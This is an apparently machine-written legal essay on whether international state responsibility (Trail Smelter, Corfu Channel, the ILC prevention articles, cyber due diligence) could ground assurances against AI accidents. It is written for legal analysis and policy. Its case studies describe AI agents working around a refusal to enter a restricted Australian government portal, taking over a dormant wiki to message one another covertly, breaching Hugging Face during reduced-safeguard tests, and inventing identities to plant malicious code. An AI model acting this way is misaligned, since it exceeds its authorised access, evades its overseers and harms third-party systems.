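# State responsibility for cross-border harm as a basis for assurances against AI accidents

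## What an assurance against AI accidents would promise

State responsibility is the part of international law that determines the consequences when a state breaks an obligation to another state. Governments and lawyers have long argued over how it applies to unintended cross-border harm, such as smoke from a smelter or fallout from a reactor. A new kind of case arose in 2026, when some AI agents broke into or took over websites in countries that had played no part in building the agents. AI agents are language models that a developer has equipped with tools, such as a web browser, and left to choose their own steps towards a goal.

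The best-documented case happened on 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia). OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was training and evaluating an unreleased model. It had set the model to research public spending on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria, according to ABC Color's *OpenAI dice que su respuesta ante la infiltración en la sanidad australiana* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives the fullest timeline, based on almost 100 pages of emails and texts that the Australian government tabled in parliament in November. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a federal health institute. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and got into parts that are closed to the public, which nobody at OpenAI had told it to do.

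Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'* reported that the portal holds aggregate figures and is separate from the systems that hold individual claims. OpenAI has said throughout that it found no sign of access to patient records, but it has been less consistent about login credentials. In its first notice to Australia, it wrote that it had no evidence the model had reached any. In its public apology of late September, which Mediafax's *Compania OpenAI și-a cerut scuze public după ce modele sale au spart un site guvernamental australian* relayed from Politico, it listed credentials among the material the model had retrieved, along with internal files and aggregate statistics. Australia could not easily have caught the discrepancy, because at first it knew only what OpenAI chose to include in an email.

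OpenAI's security team found the incident in August while reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs, and had written it up by 12 August. OpenAI did not email Australia until 10 September, twelve weeks after the event, and it used an address for the public to report security flaws. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, saw the message the next afternoon in a daily check. On 15 September it confirmed the weakness, told the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's cyber-intelligence agency) and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September, so nine days of the delay occurred within the Australian government. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, made the matter public a few days later in New York while attending the UN General Assembly.

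Officials had rated the incident's impact "low", and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called it "relatively minor", though he and Albanese both called it unacceptable. Accounts of the agent's other visits conflict. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Marles said its contact with three other Australian sites looked "entirely normal". But Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reported that the premier of New South Wales said an OpenAI agent had accessed a research database at his state's crime statistics office.

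A few months earlier, in the spring, OpenAI agents had taken over a dormant German wiki for software developers and used it to post messages to one another. Researchers later counted roughly 17,000 posts on the site, which had seen about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). By June, the wiki's moderators were deleting pages. Fortune (2026) reported that the posting stopped abruptly after visitors apparently linked to OpenAI looked at the site. The researchers inferred that staff had found out and shut the agents down. OpenAI acknowledged the episode only on 5 September, the day after the researchers published. It explained that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour that a model's developer did not intend.

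In July, OpenAI models undergoing security tests with reduced safeguards reached the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Both companies are American, so the breach is a poor test of what states owe one another, but it prompted the search that uncovered the Australian incident. OpenAI has since notified "dozens of third parties" of unwanted activity by its models, Information Age reported. Anthropic, a rival laboratory, disclosed a fourth incident of its own in September.

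In *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state sovereignty* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the international lawyer Tsvetelina van Benthem observed that these episodes had so far set companies against each other or against governments, but might soon affect relations between states. Albanese's own account supports her observation, since he took his "extreme concern" to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. An assurance would give a country in his position another government to contact.

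### What the promise covers

An accident assurance is a state's promise to other states about unintended harm from AI systems developed or run under its jurisdiction. The state that gives it is a *developing state*, meaning one under whose jurisdiction companies or agencies build frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. The term does not refer to national income. The state with the most reason to ask for an assurance is a *forgoing state*, one that has agreed, or might agree, not to develop frontier AI.

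"Unintended" means that neither the state nor the operator wanted the harm, though somebody may still be at fault. Dana McKay, a computing academic at RMIT University in Melbourne, told Information Age that calling the Medicare hack misaligned was "a bit disingenuous, because the models are programmed to overcome obstacles". An operator that gives such a model internet access and fewer safeguards than its public products have can hardly claim that a break-in was unimaginable. The break-in was still an accident, just as a chemical spill from a badly maintained tank is an accident. If a government or a criminal had aimed the agent at the portal, the assurance would not cover the case.

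Older promises not to attack a state, or to defend it, do not cover accidents like the Medicare portal incident. In 1995 the five recognised nuclear powers declared that they would not use nuclear weapons against states that had renounced them under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, with exceptions in most cases. A promise like this governs only what a state decides to do. No government decided to enter the Medicare portal, and the Signals Directorate saw "no indication" of malicious targeting, so the United States could have kept such a promise and the incident would still have happened. Alliances go further and promise defence. Australia has had a defence treaty with the United States since 1951, but that treaty is about armed attack, and here the trouble came from a company in the ally's own territory.

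A forgoing state would want more than this because its own laws reach so little of the risk. The model in the June incident was not on sale in Australia or anywhere else, so no Australian rule about which AI products may enter the market would have kept it out. A decision about test conditions, made in the United States under American law, would have. A state that gives up building frontier AI also gives up a form of leverage. Two states that both build it are exposed to each other's accidents, which gives them some mutual reason to be careful. The forgoing state is exposed to accidents from both but cannot offer similar care or threaten similar harm in return.

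A state that forgoes developing AI can still benefit from it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) described an Australian government keen for American AI firms to invest in the country, and a forgoing state would presumably go on using AI that others had built. But those gains depend on access, which the developing state or its companies can withdraw, while the forgoing state would remain exposed to accidents.

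### Four promises in one

An accident assurance contains four promises, and a state could give any of them without the rest.

To prevent accidents, the state developing the AI would first undertake to make its laboratories test agents behind effective barriers, and to check that they do. Laboratories say they already do some of this voluntarily. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary committee in October that the company now monitors models in real time during tests and that an alarm goes off if they access the internet in an unforeseen way, Infobae reported. A company can drop such a practice when money or time runs short, but under an assurance the state would have a duty to other states to ensure that the practice continued.

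When prevention fails, the harmed state needs to be told quickly and may need technical help. OpenAI did worst on notification in the Medicare case, where it found the intrusion in August but reported it only in September. Kwon conceded that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", and said that the company had since reported another improper access to the government of New South Wales within 48 hours. Quick warning also helps prevent an accident from being mistaken for an attack. *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance* (Hendrix, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had broken into its infrastructure, and that OpenAI said only some days later that the models were its own. A delay that is awkward between two American companies could be dangerous between two governments that already suspect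 each other of espionage.

The promise to pay covers the loss that remains. After the Medicare incident, that loss was modest. It consisted of investigators' hours, a portal out of service, and the work of moving the portal's data to a better-protected site. In larger accidents, the sums matter more, and so does whether the laboratory or its state owes them.

Finally, the developing state would promise to answer before a tribunal that can settle disagreements about the other three promises. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, can hear a case only if both sides have consented. Consent is much harder to give once a claim has been made, so a forgoing state would want it beforehand. Domestic prosecution is a weak substitute. Blaine Hattie, an Australian lawyer, told Information Age that AI agents are "a poor fit" for computer-crime offences, because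 an agent has no legal personality and cannot hold intent or knowledge. A prosecutor would have to prove the intent or knowledge of the people or the company behind it.

### Terms the law supplies

International lawyers mostly distinguish responsibility from liability, though everyday English treats them as near synonyms. Under the articles that the International Law Commission (ILC), the UN body that codifies international law, completed in 2001, a state is responsible when conduct that counts as its own breaches an international obligation. The state must then stop the conduct and make full reparation. Liability is a duty to pay for harm, and it may exist even where nobody broke a rule. The standard example is the 1972 convention on damage by space objects, under which the state that launches a satellite pays for any damage it causes on the ground, however careful the launch. Under a rule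 like that, Australia would need to show damage and where it came from. Under the rules on responsibility, it would also have to show that the United States had failed in some duty, which would take a much longer argument.

A state breaches a duty of result whenever the forbidden thing happens, but it breaches a duty of conduct only if it fails to make a proper effort. The 1961 convention on diplomatic relations has both in a single article. The host state's own agents may not enter an embassy without permission, which is a duty of result. The host must also take "all appropriate steps" to protect the building against everyone else, which is a duty of conduct, so if a mob gets past a serious police guard, the host has not necessarily breached its duty. Lawyers call the level of effort that a duty of conduct requires *due diligence*.

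The embassy rule depends on who enters, and AI accidents raise the same issue. Live Science reported that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, found that agents took unsanctioned actions in the real world in 10 of 122 test runs. In one of the worst cases, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented identities to win over its maintainer. If that had affected another country's systems, a state body would have been running the test. OpenAI is a private company, and its conduct does not become that of the United States merely because its offices are there. A forgoing state would therefore like a promise of result ("no agent from our territory will enter your government's systems"), which the June incident would have broken. States developing AI are much more likely to offer a promise of effort.

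The source of a duty also matters. Treaties bind the states that join them, while custom, which grows out of general practice that states accept as law, also binds states that never signed anything. The usual view exempts states that objected persistently while the rule was forming. A forgoing state can invoke custom today, even against a developing state that would never sign a treaty on AI. But custom cannot easily supply detail. It contains no 48-hour deadline for reporting a stray agent and no schedule of payments, so the parties would have to put those in writing. A treaty is the most obvious way to do so, but a state can also bind itself by a public declaration. The ICJ held in 1974 that France had done this when it publicly declared an end to its atmospheric nuclear tests, because it had meant to be bound.

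### Intrusion, disruption, catastrophe

How much an assurance is worth to a forgoing state depends on the size of the accident. An *intrusion* is unauthorised entry into or use of systems abroad that causes no loss beyond the cost of investigation and repair. The Medicare and German cases are both intrusions. All the cross-border AI accidents in this group of incidents are of this kind, and they are the hardest to fit into the law, which generally requires *significant harm*, meaning harm that is more than detectable but need not be serious. Copying a file of health statistics may not meet that threshold.

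A *costly disruption* stops services that people depend on and causes measurable losses. The nearest precedent, which did not involve an AI agent, came in July 2024, when the American security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and it grounded flights and disrupted hospitals in many countries. A promise to pay would help victims most with damage of this size, because the loss is large enough to be worth claiming and small enough for a company, an insurer or a treasury to cover.

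Whether an incident counts as intrusion or disruption is a poor guide to how the agent behaved. In June the agent met a refusal, worked around it and reached an ageing statistics server. The same persistence against a hospital network or a payments system could have caused an accident one level more serious, even with the same model and the same precautions by OpenAI. A low-impact incident is therefore weak evidence that the state where the AI was developed was taking enough care.

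A *catastrophe* would kill people on a large scale or do more damage than anyone could make good. No AI system has caused one, and estimates of the chance vary enormously. A promise of compensation would mean little, because the state that owed it might be unable to pay or might be among the victims. A warning would still help if it came early enough for others to act on it. Otherwise, protection depends entirely on prevention, so a forgoing state that fears catastrophe most would do better to bargain for a say in how laboratories test and contain their models than for a larger compensation fund.

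## The duty to prevent cross-border harm, from Trail Smelter to the 2025 climate opinion

International law already contains a version of the first promise, to prevent accidents. The *no-harm principle*, a rule of customary international law, requires a state to take care that activities under its jurisdiction do not cause significant harm to other states. But courts have applied it mostly to pollution and have seldom made an unwilling state pay for breaking it. Both limits go back to the first case, which concerned a lead and zinc smelter in British Columbia.

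### The smelter at Trail

The smelter stood in a gorge at Trail, about seven miles from the American border. In 1925 and 1927 the Canadian company that owned it raised two of its stacks to 409 feet and greatly increased production. The smelter's sulphur emissions rose from about 4,700 tons a month in 1924 to nearly 10,000 in 1930. Sulphur dioxide drifted down the Columbia River valley onto farms and forests in the state of Washington. UNRIAA's *Trail smelter case* (1952), an entry in the UN's series of arbitral awards, contains this history, the treaty and the two awards that settled the dispute.

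J. H. Stroh, who farmed a few miles south of the border, made the first formal complaint in 1926. The company investigated, accepted that its fumes were doing damage and paid some farmers. The payments stopped in 1928, after local people formed an association whose members could not settle without its board's consent. By then the American government had taken up the matter with Canada, and the two governments had referred it to their joint commission for border problems.

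The International Joint Commission's *Injury to property in the State of Washington* (1931) put all damage up to the start of 1932 at $350,000. The commissioners refused to count the lost trade of shopkeepers in Northport, the nearest American town, because they thought the loss too indirect. They also recommended that the company finish building plants to turn its waste sulphur into acid, and keep reducing the fumes until they did no damage across the border. The new plants and the Depression brought emissions down to 3,400 tons a month in 1932, but emissions had doubled by 1935.

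In April 1935 the two governments signed a convention at Ottawa. Canada agreed to pay the $350,000. A tribunal of an American, a Canadian and a Belgian chairman was to decide whether the damage had continued since 1932, what Canada owed for it, and how the smelter should operate in future. In 1938 the tribunal awarded a further $78,000 for the period up to October 1937, with $16,000 for timber and the rest for other land. It rejected the claims for livestock, town property and lost business.

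The tribunal also refused to reimburse the American government for investigating the fumes, because it did not think the two governments had meant "damage" to include such costs. When the United States pressed the point, the tribunal replied in 1941 that it knew of no case in which a government had recovered the cost of preparing its own proof. This is a problem for a country in Australia's position, since much of the loss in the Medicare incident was investigators' time. Australia could argue that its staff were securing a system rather than preparing a claim, but the same work often serves both purposes.

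### The 1941 award

The tribunal knew of no earlier international decision on air pollution, so it relied on general statements by legal scholars and on the US Supreme Court's rulings in disputes between American states. It concluded from these that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state. This rule applied only if the case was "of serious consequence" and the injury was "established by clear and convincing evidence".

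The second condition came from a case in which New York failed to stop a sewage scheme in New Jersey because the experts disagreed about its effects. It is stricter than the usual test in civil cases, where a claimant need only show that a claim is more likely true than not. The United States could meet it for part of its claim because both governments had installed instruments that automatically recorded sulphur dioxide in the valley from 1931. The nearest equivalent for an AI agent is the log of what it did, which the laboratory holds. A forgoing state that had to meet the Trail standard would therefore depend on records held by the other side.

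The tribunal then told the smelter how to operate. Its scientific consultants had spent three growing seasons tracking the gas with balloons and aircraft. They found that it gathered overhead on calm nights and came down when the morning sun warmed the valley. The award set an hourly limit on sulphur emissions that varied with the season, wind and turbulence. If a recorder at Columbia Gardens, roughly halfway to the border, showed 0.3 parts per million of sulphur dioxide for two successive twenty-minute periods in the growing season, and the wind was unfavourable, the smelter had to cut its emissions by four tons of sulphur an hour. If the air was also too still to disperse the gas, the smelter had to shut down until the readings fell.

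The company had to send monthly summaries to both governments, and investigators from either could inspect the plant. After 1942, a panel of scientists could amend the rules at either government's request. A forgoing state might reasonably ask for similar rules for AI laboratories, with agreed warning signs that oblige a laboratory to stop a test and a right of inspection for foreign inspectors. However, the tribunal rejected an American proposal for a fixed payment whenever the readings passed a set level, because it would have hampered the smelter too much.

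The Trail Smelter case is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. Canada had agreed to arbitrate, and the tribunal observed in 1938 that Canada had "assumed by the Convention an international responsibility" for the damage. Canada did not dispute the general principle either. In 1941 the tribunal added that Canada had a duty to control the smelter's conduct independently of the convention. Later lawyers have given that remark great weight, but nobody had argued the opposite. Because the awards involved two friendly governments that accepted the principle, they are poor evidence of what a state owes when it has accepted no obligation.

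### From fumes to a general rule

The first ruling against a state that denied responsibility came in 1949 and concerned naval mines rather than pollution. In 1946, two British destroyers had struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than forty sailors had died. The ICJ never established who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because nobody could have laid them without Albania noticing and Albania had given no warning. The court said that every state has a duty not to "knowingly" allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights.

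*Corfu Channel* extended the duty well beyond air pollution, but it also made knowledge a condition. A victim can rarely collect evidence on another state's territory, so the judges allowed Britain to rely on inference and circumstantial evidence. They also held that control of the territory did not by itself prove knowledge or shift the burden of proof to Albania. Under the same approach, a state harmed by AI could use traces on its own servers as evidence, but it would still have to prove that the other state knew.

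Governments restated the duty for the environment at the 1972 UN conference in Stockholm. Principle 21 of their declaration affirms each state's sovereign right to exploit its own resources, along with a responsibility for activities within its "jurisdiction or control". That wording covers some activities outside a state's territory, such as those on its ships, and the principle also protects the high seas and other areas that belong to no state. Principle 2 of the 1992 Rio Declaration is almost identical, but adds a reference to states' developmental policies alongside their environmental ones. Elsewhere in the Rio Declaration, governments made more practical additions by endorsing impact assessments and early notice to states at risk. *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (Pemmaraju, 2023) links the principle on notice to the Chernobyl accident.

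Neither declaration is binding. In 1996, however, the ICJ said that the duty to respect the environment of other states, and of areas beyond national control, was now part of international law. It said this in an advisory opinion for the UN General Assembly on whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons could ever be lawful. Advisory opinions are not binding either, but states and courts treat them as authoritative statements of the law. In 2010 the court applied the duty in a contested case between Argentina and Uruguay over a pulp mill on their shared river.

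The fullest account of the duty is in the ICJ's climate opinion of 23 July 2025 (United Nations, *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice on the obligations*, 2025). The court held that the duty applies even when many states and companies contribute to a risk and one state's share is hard to isolate. It rejected some governments' argument that the duty covered only direct harm from one state to another, as at Trail. The court's broader reading could matter for AI because the company that trained a model, the data centre that runs it and the user who set it to work may each be in a different country.

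The court also held that the duty exists alongside the climate treaties, and that a state outside those treaties has to show that its policies satisfy customary international law. A developing state that stayed out of an AI treaty might face the same burden. *A landmark climate verdict*, by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, notes that the judges were unanimous and treated the duty as owed to the international community as a whole. Even a state that had suffered no special injury would therefore have a legal interest in seeing it kept. But the opinion concerns the environment, and a court would have to extend it to cover harm to a hospital's computers.

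### Prevention as a procedure

A general duty to prevent harm gives officials little practical guidance. The ILC tried to provide more in its articles on prevention, which it completed in 2001 after more than two decades of work. The articles cover lawful activities that risk causing significant harm abroad through their "physical consequences", a phrase that may exclude software altogether. The General Assembly took note of the articles but never turned them into a treaty. Some of their provisions are customary international law anyway, and the rest are proposals.

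Under the articles, nobody may carry out a hazardous activity, or make a major change to one already under way, without the state's prior authorisation. Before deciding whether to grant it, the state must have an assessment of the harm that the activity could do in other countries. If an operator breaks the conditions of its permit, the state must act and, where necessary, withdraw the permit. An AI laboratory would therefore need a permit before giving a new model access to the internet, and the assessment would have to consider foreign systems as well as American ones.

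When the assessment reveals a risk, the state must notify the countries likely to be harmed and send them the technical information the assessment relied on. It must then wait up to six months for their reply before deciding whether to authorize the activity. That delay suits a dam or a chemical plant, but a laboratory can train and release a new model in the same time. A shorter period, or advance notice for a whole class of tests, would suit AI better.

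Any of the states concerned can ask for consultations to look for preventive measures that all of them can accept. They weigh the danger against the benefits of the activity, the cost of making it safer, the possibility of doing it elsewhere or by other means, and the standards that the threatened state applies at home. The last factor could help a forgoing state, which by definition has held itself to the strictest standard. But the threatened state has no veto, and if the talks fail, the state of origin may authorise the activity anyway, provided it takes the other side's interests into account. Pemmaraju, the ILC's special rapporteur when the articles were completed, explains that an earlier draft was meant to make useful activities possible despite their adverse effects, rather than to prohibit them.

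After approving the activity, the state must monitor it and exchange information with the other states for as long as it lasts. A country that believes it is at risk but has not been notified can demand an explanation and, during the talks that follow, ask for precautions or a temporary suspension. If a dispute remains unresolved after six months, either side can insist on an impartial fact-finding commission, although its report would not bind them. A state may withhold information that is vital to its national security or would reveal industrial secrets. States developing AI could be tempted to apply that exception to almost everything about an unreleased model.

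Some of these steps have firmer legal support than others. The ICJ held in the pulp mill case that a state must assess an industrial project that might do significant harm across a border, and it has since extended this duty to other activities. In the climate opinion it accepted that a state must sometimes notify and consult. It has never endorsed the six-month wait, so a forgoing state that wanted the complete procedure would have to negotiate for it.

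### How much care is due

The duty to prevent harm is one of conduct, so a state breaches it by making too little effort. Under the 2025 climate opinion, a state needs laws, administrative procedures and a means of enforcing them, and it must be vigilant in making them work. A government that relied entirely on its AI laboratories' voluntary practices would have trouble meeting that standard. Beyond this minimum, the level of care required depends mainly on how dangerous the activity is, what the state knows or could find out, and what it is able to do.

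The ILC defined risk to include both a high chance of significant harm and a low chance of disastrous harm, so a state developing AI could not dismiss a catastrophe merely because it was unlikely. It might still argue that nobody can estimate the chance. When the ICJ called the standard of care for the climate "stringent", it could rely on decades of scientific assessments and regarded the risk as beyond dispute. There is no comparable agreement about AI catastrophe. There is firmer evidence of unauthorised intrusions, which the laboratories themselves have documented.

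The court said that states must look for the information they need to judge a risk and cannot use uncertainty as an excuse. A state that ignores plausible signs of danger has already failed in its duty. OpenAI did not discover until August what its agent had done in June, and the American government could plausibly say it had not known earlier. That defence would be much weaker today, because several laboratories have now reported break-ins by their own agents. A government that did not ask what they were testing would be ignoring a known risk.

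The 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, at a plant owned by a subsidiary of an American company, prompted a long argument in the ILC about whether a state's accountability should depend on its knowledge of the risk. According to Pemmaraju, developing countries objected that they might be unable to understand risks that a foreign multinational controlled. Julio Barbosa, then the special rapporteur, first proposed that a state should be accountable only if it knew of the risk or had the means of knowing. He later suggested presuming that the state had this knowledge or means, but this did not satisfy the developing countries. A poor country that rents land to a foreign company for a data centre could raise the same objection now.

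A state could also defend itself by pointing to its limited means, because the law expects more of a state with money and experienced regulators. The ICJ added that states should use readily available technology to reduce a risk, considering its cost. Under these standards, the states that build frontier AI have few excuses. If the live monitoring that OpenAI has adopted for its tests works and is affordable, such a state would find it hard to explain why it did not require the same of every laboratory.

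None of this gives states a right to be free of risk. The *Trail Smelter* arbitrators cited a Swiss dispute about a shooting range near the border between two cantons, according to the record in UNRIAA. The federal court stopped the shooting, then allowed it to resume once the range had better protection. It rejected a demand that all danger be removed, and held that a range near the border needed no more precautions than one in the interior. A state developing AI might likewise argue that it protects foreigners as well as it protects its own citizens. That argument would be respectable if the state's domestic rules were strict, but it should fail if they were lax, because the ICJ insisted in 2025 that courts judge the standard of care objectively.

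### Harm despite proper care

Suppose a developing state licenses its laboratories, inspects them and punishes those that break the rules. An AI agent still escapes from a well-designed test through an unknown software flaw and disables hospitals in a forgoing state. Because the developing state made every effort the law requires, it has not breached the no-harm principle and owes nothing under it, no matter how many people died.

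The ILC knew about this gap and opened a separate project in 1978, because the rules on state responsibility did not deal with harm from lawful activities that states had conducted with due care. Barbosa first proposed that the state should be strictly liable, meaning that it would pay without proof of fault. Other lawyers and governments objected that a state should not be liable for lawful activities. He then proposed to make the operator liable without fault, and the state liable only if it had failed to take care. The ILC had already separated prevention from compensation in 1992 so that it could finish the work on prevention first, so the 2001 articles contain no duty to pay for harm that occurs despite proper care.

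Defenders of the rule reply that ultra-hazardous activities call for a stricter standard. The ILC took this view in its commentary on the articles, which calls for much more care in designing policy and much more vigour in enforcing it. The ICJ's reasoning in 2025 supports this view, as does that of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. The reply is therefore well supported on the level of care. At its strictest, the standard could oblige a state to forbid a test until the laboratory had shown that it could contain the model. Few governments could claim to have met such a standard after a disaster, and a single missed inspection might put them in breach.

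But even under a stricter duty of care, a state is responsible only if it fails to take the care required. There is little evidence for some writers' claim that custom already makes states strictly liable for ultra-hazardous activities. States have clearly accepted such liability only for damage caused by space objects, and they did so by treaty. Barboza's difficulties suggest that most governments did not believe a general rule existed, or did not want one.

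A state that has failed to take care may also avoid paying compensation. In the climate opinion, the ICJ required "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and the injury before a victim could obtain compensation. This can be hard to prove. In 2007, the court held that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, but it ordered no compensation because Bosnia had not shown that the killings would have been averted if Serbia had tried. A forgoing state could likewise go uncompensated if it proved that a developing state had neglected its inspections but not that an inspector would have found the flaw.

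The *Trail Smelter* tribunal gave victims more protection than the law that developed from its award. It ordered the smelter to cause no further damage that an American court would compensate in a private suit. If damage occurred, an indemnity was due even if the company had followed every operating rule, but only after the two governments had arranged how to handle the claims. This is close to the promise a forgoing state would want. The tribunal could make the order because Canada had given it the power to decide what the smelter should pay.

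## Whether the duty covers harm done through software

In the leading cases on cross-border harm, the damage came from physical things, such as the sulphur dioxide that drifted down the valley from Trail and the mines that British ships struck in the Corfu Channel. The OpenAI agent that entered the Medicare portal sent only data. To bring such an agent under the duty to prevent harm, a lawyer has to show three things, all open to dispute: that the duty is general and not limited to pollution, that loss caused through software counts as harm, and that a government can foresee the loss well enough to act.

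### The ILC's physical link

The most detailed text on prevention, the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001), may not cover harm done through software. It applies only to activities that risk significant harm abroad "through their physical consequences". The Commission set this limit to keep the subject manageable by leaving out the harm that governments do through monetary, socio-economic and similar policies. Otherwise, a country that expected to lose exports when its neighbour devalued its currency might have demanded notice and consultations.

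The commentary goes further than that reason requires. The activity must itself have "a physical quality", and the harm must flow from that quality. The ILC's example is a stockpile of weapons. The articles cover the risk that the stockpile explodes by accident, because that risk comes from the explosives themselves. They do not cover the risk that somebody fires the weapons at another country, because that does not follow from storing them.

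An opponent of extending the duty to AI could rely on this limit alone. Training a model is calculation, and an escaped agent does its damage by sending instructions to other people's computers. The harm comes from the content of those instructions rather than from any physical property of the data centre. The limit would also affect compensation, because the ILC intended the same scope for its later *Draft principles on the allocation of loss*, which deal with accidents that happen despite proper prevention.

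Data could be counted as physical because they travel as electrical signals or light, but then the limit would exclude nothing. A central bank's decision on interest rates would also qualify, since it reaches foreign markets in the same way.

A better reply is that the ILC wanted to exclude monetary and social policy and keep the subject manageable, and covering a laboratory that loses control of an agent is consistent with both aims. The weapons example supports this reply. A criminal who uses a model to attack a hospital is like the army that fires the weapons. But if an agent breaks into a computer system unprompted because its training has made it persistent, the case is more like the explosion, since the danger comes from the activity itself.

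The drafting history does not settle whether the duty covers harm done through software. In a draft commentary of June 2001, the International Law Commission (2001) wrote that the consequence must arise "in response to a natural law" and "not from an intervening policy decision". The final commentary omits both phrases without explaining why. The first would have been a serious obstacle to covering software, so its removal helps the case for extending the duty. The second also helps, because it suggested that the drafters were thinking mainly of policy-makers, but the Commission removed it too.

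The argument from purpose works reasonably well for harm that ends in something physical, such as a patient's death, but is much weaker for purely financial loss. However, the limit defines the scope of an International Law Commission project that never became a treaty, and customary law may reach further. The Commission declined to list the activities covered, partly because new technology would soon make a list out of date, but it left states free to name additional activities in their own agreements. Two governments could therefore write the training and testing of AI agents into a treaty without first agreeing on whether software is physical.

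### A duty that does not depend on smoke

The case for a wider duty rests mainly on *Corfu Channel*, where the ICJ referred to acts "contrary to the rights of other States" without mentioning pollution or any other type of harm. An 1872 arbitration also supports it. The arbitrators held Britain liable for failing to stop private shipyards from supplying warships, including the *Alabama*, to the Confederate side in the American Civil War. Britain had argued that it owed only the care that governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. The arbitrators thought this too narrow, because it ignored a state's duty to change its laws when they were inadequate. On this view, one rule covers harm from warships, mines and smoke, and it would also cover harm from software.

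*Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace* (Moynihan, 2023) explains why many lawyers are not convinced that the duty covers harm done through software. Due diligence is a standard of care, so it must attach to an existing rule. In the Corfu Channel case, Albania denied responsibility for the mines but had conceded the principle, so nobody argued it before the court. Some scholars add that the case concerned one established right, that of ships to pass through the channel. The pulp mill judgment dealt only with environmental law. In the Bosnian genocide case of 2007, the ICJ expressly declined to decide whether states have a general obligation to prevent others from breaking international law.

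The court left the question open, so that last point is weaker than it may look. *The Harm Prevention Rule in Cyberspace* (Kreuzer, 2024) disagrees with the sceptics, treating the rule as general and accepting non-physical harm as relevant to it. The wording of the precedents supports this view, but each case concerned a particular right or kind of harm, which supports the sceptics. A state harmed by an AI agent would therefore be wise to identify the right it had lost rather than rely on a general duty to be careful.

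### What governments say about cyberspace

Governments have already debated much of this question in relation to hacking. The best-known statement of the wider duty is in the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), which gives a group of experts' view of how international law applies to cyber operations. A NATO-accredited centre in Estonia hosted the project, but the manual does not bind any state. Under Rules 6 and 7, if a state knows or should know of a cyber operation from its territory that affects another state's rights and has "serious adverse consequences", it must take feasible steps to end it. According to Moynihan, the experts did not think a state had to prevent such operations or monitor its networks for them.

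At the UN, governments have agreed only on a voluntary norm. A group of government experts wrote in 2015 that states "should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts" by digital means. This wording is poorly suited to AI accidents, because a private company cannot normally commit an internationally wrongful act. France offers a way around this problem by asking whether the operation would have violated the affected state's sovereignty if the state whose territory was used had carried it out.

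By 2023, more than 25 states had described due diligence in cyberspace as a binding obligation. They included France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Costa Rica. Most states that gave a legal basis for it cited *Corfu Channel*, and only Costa Rica and Norway referred to the principle of cross-border harm. Argentina and Israel denied that a binding rule existed, New Zealand was not yet convinced, and Canada reserved its position.

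The United States and Britain, the two governments whose views matter most to a forgoing state, give less support to such a duty. The United States said it had not found the state practice needed to support a general obligation, or a belief among states that the law requires one. Britain argued that states would hardly have called the norm non-binding if they thought it was already law. The United States did accept, as a matter of policy, that a state must take reasonable steps once it has been told of harmful activity. In the Medicare case, those steps would have come too late, because Australia itself learned of the intrusion only long afterwards.

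Australia's own position would not have helped it much either. In 2020 Australia said a state should act once it is "aware of an internationally wrongful act" that starts in or passes through its territory. Nothing published so far shows that the American government was aware of the intrusion in June. Australia would do better to argue, as Norway and Sweden have, that a state can breach the duty if it ought to have known.

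China's position is harder to determine. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) quotes Xi Jinping as saying in 2015 that no state should "engage in, connive at or support" cyber activities that undermine another country's security. Conniving suggests that a government knows what is happening and lets it continue, which is close to the test in *Corfu Channel*. But a political speech does not show that China accepts a legal duty of care, and Xi's words would not cover an accident the government did not know about.

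Supporters of a binding duty want a claim they can use when they cannot prove that a government ordered an attack. After criminal hackers disrupted Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, in 2021, President Biden said there was no evidence that the Russian government was responsible, but that Russia had "some responsibility to deal with this" because the hackers were based there. A binding duty would have given that complaint a legal basis. Some states think a breach would also allow the victim state to take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps to make another state comply.

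Opponents worry that the duty is vague and that countermeasures could escalate a dispute. They also point out that no government can track everything that leaves its networks, and that a duty to monitor could become an excuse for surveillance. A state that acts on what it knows may reveal secret intelligence methods.

Most of these objections are weaker for frontier AI laboratories than for hackers. Hackers hide, but the few companies that train the most capable models are known, and a regulator can inspect their test logs without reading private citizens' email. Secrecy remains a problem, particularly where intelligence agencies use the same models. The United States and Britain could therefore accept a duty limited to frontier laboratories without giving up their general position on cyberspace, though their present statements do not commit them to such a duty.

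Even if the supporters' view prevailed, it might give a forgoing state too little assurance. The narrow duty in the *Tallinn Manual* begins when an operation is under way, and an AI agent can finish its work before any official hears of it. Some scholars favour a continuing duty of vigilance, including technical measures to intercept harmful operations and laws that require companies to report incidents. This is much closer to the prevention an accident assurance would promise, but governments find this version of the duty the hardest to accept.

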